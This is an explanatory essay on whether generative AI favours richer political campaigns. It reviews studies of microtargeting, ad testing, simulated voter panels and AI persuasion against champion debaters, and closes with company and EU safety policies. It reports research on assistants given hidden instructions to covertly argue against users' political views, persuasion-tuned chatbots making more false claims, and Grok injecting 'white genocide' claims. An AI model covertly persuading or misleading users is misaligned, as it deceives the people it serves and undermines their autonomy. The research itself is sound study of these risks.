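Generative AI might make that phase unnecessary if an LLM could work out by itself what would persuade a given voter. Two experiments published in 2024 tested this on models that are now long out of date, and their results seemed to conflict. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a message of about 200 words for each of several thousand Americans. Some messages drew on up to nine facts about the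 reader, such as age, religion and party, while others drew on false facts or none.

| Gain in support over people who read no message (points) | Generic | Correctly targeted | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

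The generic messages did better on average than the correctly targeted ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Extra facts about the reader had no measurable effect either.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reached a more alarming conclusion in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They asked British participants to rate how persuasive political ads seemed from 1 to 5, and measured their openness to new experiences. People gave higher ratings to real Facebook ads that suited their own level of openness. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for more open and less open people. The matching effect was less than half as strong for the ChatGPT ads as for the real ones, and too weak to rule out chance for the GPT-3 ads. Even so, the researchers estimated that a perfect match would win over about 2,500 more people in every 100,000.

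"Winning over" here means that someone rated the ad above the middle of the scale, which is a much smaller effect than changing a vote. Simchon and colleagues compared ads that suited people with ads that suited them less, while Hackenburg and Margetts compared targeted messages with a good generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts also found that correctly targeted GPT-4 messages did somewhat better than wrongly targeted ones (4.8 points against 3.1, a gap that could be chance), so on this shared comparison the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. But a campaign choosing what to send needs to know whether targeting beats the generic message, and Hackenburg and Margetts found no sign that it did.

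Later studies also mostly find that personalizing AI messages adds little. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) report that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and that microtargeted messages did not clearly outperform a single generic one. Personalization added less than half a point in the chatbot conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalized donation appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, which tested product ads rather than political ones, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that AI ads written for a personality type only matched human work, while AI ads built on general principles, such as citing an authority,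 won 59 percent of comparisons.

Targeting based on wrong data can work less well than no targeting. Wrongly targeted GPT-4 messages were only half as persuasive as generic ones, and wrongly personalized donation appeals also consistently did worse. A campaign with an old or incomplete list should probably send everyone the same message.

Thousands of versions also need checking. LaChapelle and Tucker warned that AI tools invent promises and take different positions for different audiences, and that small teams can't read everything the tools produce. If each version takes two minutes to read, a thousand versions take 33 hours. The candidate and volunteer in the earlier example, who had 20 hours a week between them, would need nearly two weeks.

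All of this weakens the argument that rich campaigns will pull ahead through personalized messages. Laws that make campaigns disclose targeting may not change much either way. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025) found that ads matched to people's personalities remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. Simchon and colleagues expect any benefit to go mainly to those who can deliver targeted messages to very large populations.

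### What testing finds

The better argument that generative AI widens spending advantages concerns choosing one good ad for everybody. Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that the testing firm Swayable ran in 2018 and 2020 for 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. Over 500,000 people each watched one of 617 ads, or an unrelated public service video, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidates. The data include every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns could not leave out tests of ads that did badly. Four of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable.

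| Effect of one ad on vote choice, measured at once (points) | Average ad | Typical distance of an ad from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, races below president | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, races below president | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, after removing the random noise in each test. (The 1.4 is the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.) On average, the standard deviation is about half the average effect, so ads are commonly 50 percent better or worse than average.

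Nobody seems able to tell which ads will work by looking at them. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each ad for features that academics and consultants believe matter, such as tone, emotion, testimonials and the kind of person speaking. Only one of 39 tests found a feature that predicted success in the same way across elections. "Pushy" ads improved opinions of the candidate in both 2020 groups, but did not reliably win votes. Expensive-looking ads had no consistent advantage. This helps small campaigns in one respect, because a rich rival gains little from polish or a consultant's instinct unless it also tests its ads.

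To estimate the value of testing ads, Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns in which every $200 of advertising wins a vote and each ad costs $15,000 to make. For each budget, they calculated the number of ads and test subjects that would win the most votes. The best plans spent about 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on experiments.

| Media budget | Votes without testing | Votes with testing | Cost per vote with testing |
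|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 6,581 | $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 40,197 | $124 |

The larger campaign has five times the money but gains almost ten times as many votes from testing. The same improvement in an ad wins five times as many extra votes with five times the airtime. The larger campaign can also afford to test more ads on more people, so it finds a better one. If both campaigns spend about 11 percent of their budgets on experiments, then by these figures the larger one ends up with an ad about 80 percent better than average, and the smaller one with an ad a little under 50 percent better.

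The main weakness is the untested assumption that an ad which does 50 percent better in a survey also does 50 percent better on television. Some ads might make a strong first impression that fades quickly. The simulation also assumes that votes rise in proportion to spending, with no diminishing returns.

Most close races already involve testing. Swayable tested ads for Democrats in 20 of the 36 House races that the Cook Political Report called toss-ups before the 2022 election, up from 6 of 30 in 2018, and it isn't the only such firm. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* says it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. When two well-funded rivals both test, neither gains much on the other, but campaigns too small to test fall behind.

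### What AI changes about testing

Cheap production makes testing more valuable to campaigns that can pay for it. Suppose testing an ad on 2,000 people costs $5,000. If production costs $15,000, each tested ad costs $20,000, so $100,000 covers five. The head of an AI advertising company wrote in a Campaigns & Elections opinion piece that entry-level production costs hundreds of dollars. At $500, each tested ad costs $5,500, so $100,000 covers 18.

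The expected gain from running the ad with the best test result is roughly

gain = *r* × *s* × *m*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the ads' effects as a share of the average effect (0.51 here), *m* depends on the number of ads and *r* is the correlation between an ad's test result and its true effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, *m* is 1.16 for five ads, 1.82 for 18 and 1.87 for 20. A perfect test has an *r* of 1. With 2,000 people per ad and ads that vary as they did below the presidential level in 2020, *r* is probably about 0.5. The best of five ads then beats the average by 30 percent, and the best of 18 by 46 percent.

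But even a rich campaign can't afford to test the thousands of versions that AI makes possible. Testing 1,000 ads on 2,000 people each would cost $5 million, the whole budget of the hypothetical large campaign. AI versions may also vary less than ads from different teams. When LaChapelle and Tucker gave the same prompts to several AI tools in 2023, they got remarkably similar ads. Today's models may do better, but if every version has the same effect, *s* is zero and testing is a waste of money. More versions also don't fix a muddled message, as the Campaigns & Elections piece points out.

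The small campaign has $35,000 for distribution and the large one has $4.75 million. Suppose each vote costs $200, both campaigns have five AI-made ads, and testing the ads costs a fixed $25,000. The large campaign would lose 125 votes by buying less airtime but gain nearly 7,000 overall. The small campaign would have only $10,000 left to show its better ad, and its votes would fall from 175 to 65. Testing two ads on 1,000 people each would cost only $5,000, but it would find an ad just 11 percent better, and the small campaign would still lose about nine votes. A campaign needs a distribution budget of about $108,000 to break even on the full $25,000 test.

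### Voter files and a campaign's own records

A campaign also has to know whom to contact. American election offices keep lists of registered voters that show their names, addresses and which elections they voted in, but not how they voted. Prices vary widely by state. Ohio lets anyone download its list for free, while Wisconsin has charged $25 plus $5 for every 1,000 voters, up to $12,500 for the whole state. At that rate, the list for a council district with 20,000 voters costs $125, which almost any candidate can afford. Many states forbid commercial use of the lists but let candidates use them.

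The raw lists are less useful than a full voter file, which commercial vendors and the parties build by adding phone numbers, consumer data and estimates of how each person is likely to vote. A candidate who can't pay a vendor usually depends on the party for this file, which can be a problem if the party doesn't favour them. In December 2015, the Democratic National Committee cut off Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign from the party's file after Sanders staff had looked at Hillary Clinton's data during a software fault. Sanders had the money to sue and soon got access back, but a first-time challenger to an incumbent probably wouldn't have the money to sue.

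Voting history may be the most useful data on a cheap voter list, at least for getting supporters to vote. In Campaigns & Elections' *How a Direct Mail Test in New Jersey Helped Sway Voters*, a practitioner says that letters to infrequent voters worked better when they referred to the person's own past behaviour than when they made ideological or general appeals. The best letter added about 200 votes even in a small test. An LLM can easily write such letters from the list, without consumer data.

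Campaigns that use cheap lists also end up contacting the same people. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that campaigns' use of voting history has contributed to a growing gap between the shares of rich and poor citizens they contact. In the 2018 midterms, 70 percent of citizens with family incomes above $100,000 reported voting, compared with 40 percent of those below $30,000. A poorly funded campaign that relies on voting history will therefore compete with its rival's mail in the same homes. It might get more attention from people the rival ignores, but those people are less likely to vote.

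Campaigns add their own records to the voter list, such as which issues a voter raised at the door, who asked for a yard sign and who replied to a text. These records matter because campaigns get little other feedback. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling widgets on Facebook learns who bought one and can keep improving its targeting, while campaigns rarely get reliable information about how people voted.

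Campaigns that talk to more voters get more of these records. The Wisconsin chatbot had up to 21,316 conversations in three weeks, and its owners could learn something about a voter from each one. An LLM can read them all and sort them by topic, which would take people weeks. A candidate can read 200 conversations in an evening, so AI analysis saves the large campaign far more labour. But in a small district, the candidate's own records can be the best data available. Cook, a state house candidate, knocked on 4,500 doors and had a chance to learn things about those households that no vendor sells.

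### Simulated voters

A small campaign that can't afford to test ads on people might be able to test them on simulated voters. In a simulated voter panel, each prompt describes a real or invented person, and an LLM answers questions as that person. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) describes "digital twins" of people who had taken part in an experiment. The researchers gave an LLM each participant's demographic details and personality scores, then showed it what that participant had seen. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), simulated users read a social media feed, see which people they follow plan to vote, and then vote or abstain. Researchers can change the message while keeping everything else the same, as in an experiment on people.

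Republican strategists already buy such panels from a company called Aaru, Axios reports. They use them to ask simulated voters from a particular area about candidates or events, and to predict how voters will respond to ads. Another platform, MiroFish, uses polls and news stories to forecast how an event such as the end of the Iran war might change opinions. Users told Axios that Aaru does a good job and is much faster and cheaper than polling. They gave no accuracy figures, and they were professionals working for a national party's campaigns, not candidates with one volunteer.

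Evidence is mixed on how accurately LLMs simulate voters' opinions. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an early study in which GPT-3 reproduced the presidential preferences of some groups of Americans. They also cite a test of nine LLMs on 22 demographic groups in which none matched the groups' actual opinions, even when told to answer as a member of the group. Training may contribute to the problem by pushing models towards the most common view within a group. A model that always gives the typical Democrat's answer is bad at predicting the views of the unusual Democrats who might switch sides.

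LLMs may be better at predicting the effect of a message than at matching opinions. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and three other researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. But those experiments covered very different subjects, and people change their minds much more easily on some than on others. Ranking five similar ads for the same candidate is harder, so the correlation for such ads is probably much lower.

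A simulated panel doesn't have to be very accurate to help a small campaign. The table adds a simulated panel to the earlier example, at an invented price of $500. In the third row, the panel is half as accurate as a real test (an *r* of 0.25), so it finds an ad 15 percent better than average. In the last row, it is as accurate as a real test.

| Who tests five AI-made ads | Small campaign's votes | Large campaign's votes | Ratio | Vote gap |
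|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 175 | 23,750 | 136:1 | 23,575 |
| Only the large campaign, on real people | 175 | 30,713 | 176:1 | 30,538 |
| Large campaign on real people, small one on a poor simulated panel | 198 | 30,713 | 155:1 | 30,514 |
| Both on an excellent simulated panel | 224 | 30,872 | 138:1 | 30,648 |

The poor panel wins the small campaign 23 votes and reverses about half of the change in the ratio that occurred when its rival began testing. At $500, a panel would pay for itself with an *r* of only about 0.03. The excellent panel returns the ratio almost to its starting level, but the vote gap is still 30 percent wider than when nobody tested, because both campaigns have better ads and the large one shows its ad about 138 times as often.

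A large campaign can use a simulated panel to cut 1,000 AI-made ads to 20, then test those on real people. Even a mediocre panel is useful for this, because it only has to discard the weakest ads. A small campaign that can't afford the tests on real people has to run the ad the panel ranks first.

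## Persuasive AI: how strong it is, who can build it and who can reach voters

Testing can make an ad perhaps 50% more effective. AI that talks to voters might add much more, and it isn't obvious who would gain. In the earlier example with invented budgets, an equal gain in persuasiveness for both campaigns widened the larger one's lead. Stronger persuasion would therefore favour the richer side even if both had the same chatbot, unless campaigns run out of voters willing to talk before they run out of money.

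### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic.

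The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were the top 10% of 1,154 people in an online persuasion contest. The 19 canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

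| Persuader | Gain in agreement over the comparison group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models gained about 13 points. The researchers also estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders separately, and none beat the AI's average.

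Coaching barely helped the debaters. Forty-three of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance. The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

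A voter who answers a campaign's text probably won't want to read 294 words at a time, so a texting chatbot may be closer to the slowed-down AI than to the full-speed one. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and few campaigns have such a debater on staff.

Campaigns with money have always been able to hire persuaders. A 14-minute conversation with a canvasser paid $20 an hour costs $4.67 in wages, while Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation to run the LLM. A large campaign can use AI to save wages and persuade better, and a campaign that could never afford canvassers gets a skilled persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues write that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, or could give more influence to the organisations that already have the most resources and can deploy the best systems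 most widely.

The researchers also tested fundraising, with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. As with fundraising emails, the campaign with the longer list of supporters would gain most from using the AI.

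When the researchers followed up in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, most of the persuasion had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign that wins people over in the spring would have to talk to most of them again in the autumn, and a campaign with little money may be able to pay for only one round.

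### Petitions and voting intentions

Changing an opinion doesn't necessarily change what someone does. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

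The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. So few data points can't rule out a moderate link, but the best strategy for changing opinions, arguing with facts about the issue, was also the worst for getting signatures. It raised the signature rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques.

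Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. If voting works like signing, AI conversations would be especially good at turning out sympathisers, and the candidate with more sympathisers on file would benefit most.

The experiment described earlier, in which an AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, measured something closer to votes. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues published it in *Nature* in December 2025 with similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Besides the 3.9-point shift towards Harris already mentioned, the AI moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Effects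 in Canada and Poland were about three times as large, and The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters there. Americans may have been harder to move because so many had already made up their minds about Trump.

When the researchers stopped the AI from citing facts, its persuasive effect on voters fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland.

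David Rand, one of the researchers, said about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, as did one in 25 in the United States. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that a third of the American effect remained a month later. If every switch went the intended way, the American effect was four votes per 100 conversations at first and about 1.3 a month later. The Wisconsin chatbot needed two to four net votes per 100 conversations to match television. By this rough measure, it could have done so only if it reached people just before they voted and if people who answer an unexpected text are as persuadable as people who signed up for a study.

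### What makes a chatbot persuasive and what it costs

If only the largest models could persuade well, the companies that own them and the campaigns that could pay for them would have a lasting lead. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes a common fear that growing computing power will concentrate influence among a few powerful actors. In 2025 experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 LLMs, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's size affected its persuasiveness less than what developers and users did with it once it was built.

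| Change to the AI | Effect before (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, leading companies' models | 9.8 | 0.6 |

The instruction to use facts takes only a sentence or two in the prompt, so it costs nothing. The researchers estimate that it made the AI's messages more persuasive than ten times the computing power would have, and no campaign could pay for that much computing.

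Choosing among replies takes more work. The researchers used 56,283 persuasive conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a free 8-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Training models only to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

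Running the small model costs little, but collecting the conversations is expensive. At the $2.39 that Chen and colleagues paid for each conversation on a survey panel, 56,283 of them would cost about $135,000. That is nearly three times the hypothetical small campaign's budget and 2.7 percent of the large one's. A vendor with 50 clients, about as many as Convos had by July 2026, could split that cost among them at about $2,700 each. Poor campaigns could therefore rent a specially tuned chatbot, at a price that would depend on how many vendors compete.

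Campaigns also can't just download the data. Hackenburg and colleagues kept nearly all the transcripts from their 2026 experiments private under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They did so partly because transcripts labeled with how much they changed people's views could help others train persuasive models. The policy makes misuse harder, but it also means that campaigns wanting to train such models still have to pay to collect new conversations.

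Large AI companies still have an advantage that a small campaign can't copy. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness in a direct comparison, and the only known difference between them was the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. A company that understood what caused the gap could make its models more persuasive without telling anyone. Today any campaign the company accepts as a customer can rent such a model at the same price, so this gives the company an advantage over everybody else more than it gives rich campaigns an advantage over poor ones.

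The gains can also be combined. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, instructions and tuning would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. The average version they tested moved them by 9.4 and 15.2 points.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Changes that made the AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. Across all the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the AI's checkable claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. With the most persuasive combination of changes, an estimated 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

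False claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims seems to get more of them wrong.

Voters can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. Lin and colleagues also found that AI models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

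A campaign that uses persuasive AI risks a reporter or an opponent noticing a false claim. A conversation with the most persuasive AI contained about 22 checkable claims, so 1,000 conversations would contain about 22,000, too many to check by hand. A large campaign can pay people to check a sample of the conversations, lawyers to handle complaints and engineers to restrict the AI to approved facts. A small campaign has to either trust the AI or limit it to a short list of safe claims, which would probably make it less persuasive.

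### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments paid people to take part in conversations meant to persuade them. Velez and colleagues instead tested a general-purpose chatbot that people used for other things and that also argued politics. They built it with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

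In August 2026, after four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant during that time. At the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

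| Shift in the intended direction | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance. One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert hints.

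Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. Basic income was an easy subject to bring up, because people often ask about money and work. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent.

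Even people who received the argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so its rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hints were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Their effect may also have faded quickly. It looked larger among people who had given the assistant an opening within a day of the final survey, though the researchers caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

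Users in the covert group were more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Noticing the bias may also make users harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. A campaign's own chatbot may have this problem from the start, because users know which side it supports.

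### What owning the channel is worth

The covert effect is tiny per person, but a company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have to recruit people to talk to it. In Wisconsin, at most 1.8 percent of the people who received a text had a conversation. If each conversation had moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as the open conversation did, the average shift among everyone who got a text would have been at most 0.0065 standard deviations. The covert assistant shifted its users by an average of 0.034, about five times as much, with a far weaker argument.

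This comparison favors the assistant because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with it and chose a subject on which few people have firm views. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. However, they changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade.

If a company had 10 million voters among its users and persuaded one in 100, it would persuade 100,000 people. At $200 a vote, a Senate campaign would have to spend $20 million on television to win as many votes, while the company's extra cost would be close to nothing. But changing an opinion on basic income isn't the same as changing a vote, and the true share persuaded may be zero.

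The main restraint on a company is the risk of exposure. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Subtler bias would have a smaller effect, and Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could still detect it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for political changes. To have a large effect, a company would have to argue openly, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away.

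Users could also bring politics up themselves, but they rarely do. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. People who ask are probably the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

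Campaigns may try to influence these answers by publishing material for chatbots to find and repeat. Velez and colleagues suggest that biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested, but they did not test this. If it works, campaigns would have another thing to spend money on, much as companies pay to rank higher in search results. Little-known candidates might still gain from it, because chatbots have few other sources about candidates the press ignores.

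Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that even if both sides have the same chatbot, its supplier could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the chatbot will argue for. Rich and poor candidates would then depend equally on the company, and equal access wouldn't protect either of them.

### What cheaper persuasion does in theory

In *Polarization by Design*, the economist Nadav Kunievsky (2025) models what leaders would do with cheaper persuasion. In the model, a leader needs majority support to enact a policy and can pay to change public opinion. Which of two policies the leader prefers changes with circumstances from one period to the next. Enacting the preferred policy is worth *H* to the leader. Moving a share *x* of the public costs *c*(*x*), which rises increasingly fast as *x* grows.

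The most a leader will move opinion for a single win is the distance at which the cost equals *H*. Kunievsky uses the cost *kx*² in the numerical examples, which makes that distance

reach = √(*H* ÷ *k*)

If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, *k* falls to a quarter and the reach doubles.

In Kunievsky's model, a leader with no rival either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. Suppose 40 percent of the public supports the policy the leader wants now. The leader pays to win over another 10 percent and stops at half, since a tie is enough. An evenly divided public is also the cheapest to shift the other way when circumstances change. The cheaper persuasion becomes, the faster opinion moves towards 50–50. Kunievsky calls this polarization, meaning division rather than hostility.

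With two opposed leaders who take turns in power, the rival can also easily tip an even split. The leader in power may therefore push support so far past half that the rival won't pay to reverse it. The margin needed past half equals the rival's reach. With *H* set to 1, the leader needs 60 percent support when *k* is 100, 70 percent when *k* is 25, and 100 percent when *k* is 4. When *k* is below 4, no majority is safe, and opinion in Kunievsky's simulations converges on an even split again.

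Kunievsky's model gives both leaders the same costs, so it has no rich or poor side. The table uses invented numbers to extend the model to leaders with different costs.

| Invented costs, *H* = 1 | Rich leader's reach | Poor leader's reach | Support that keeps the rich leader's policy safe | Support that keeps the poor leader's policy safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (*k* = 25 and 100) | 20 points | 10 points | 60% | 70% |
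| Persuasion four times cheaper for both | 40 points | 20 points | 70% | 90% |
| Persuasion 25 times cheaper for both | 100 points | 50 points | 100% | impossible |

When persuasion costs a quarter as much, the rich leader's reach is still twice the poor leader's, but the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. The poor leader now needs 90 percent support to be safe, which is very rare in real democracies. If persuasion becomes 25 times cheaper, even the rich leader can't keep a majority without convincing everyone, so each side can win whenever its turn comes. In this extension, moderately cheaper persuasion helps the rich side, but extremely cheap persuasion removes most of its advantage.

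The model describes governments more than candidates, since only the leader in power can change opinion in it. It also assumes that opinion stays where a leader puts it until somebody pays to move it. But in the follow-up to the debater experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk by roughly 85 percent after about ten months. A leader who wanted a safe majority would therefore have to keep paying for it, which favours whoever has the steadier income.

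### Persuasion in the safety policies of AI companies and the EU

AI companies publish policies listing the dangerous abilities they test new models for, and they disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI included it in 2023, defining a "high" level as roughly the ability to shift opinion across a whole country, as a presidential debate might. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would instead address the risk through its rules for users, including the ban on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

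Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Anthropic's policy in 2025 set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion, which the company handled through its rules on election-related use.

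The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. This risk covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code, which committed OpenAI and Anthropic to assessing a risk that their own policies did not track.

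It is unclear whether the chatbots that beat champion debaters would cross any of these thresholds. A 13-point shift in a paid survey is large, but it fades, and the thresholds concern harm to a whole society, which also depends on how many people a model reaches. Velez and colleagues argue that tests of AI persuasion should measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use.

The four thresholds and definitions concern how much harm a model could do, not whether one candidate can afford a better model or more conversations than another. A chatbot that helped the richer side win every close race through honest argument could be acceptable under all four. None of the policies has a rule on access to persuasive models equivalent to the American rule on equal television rates for rival candidates.
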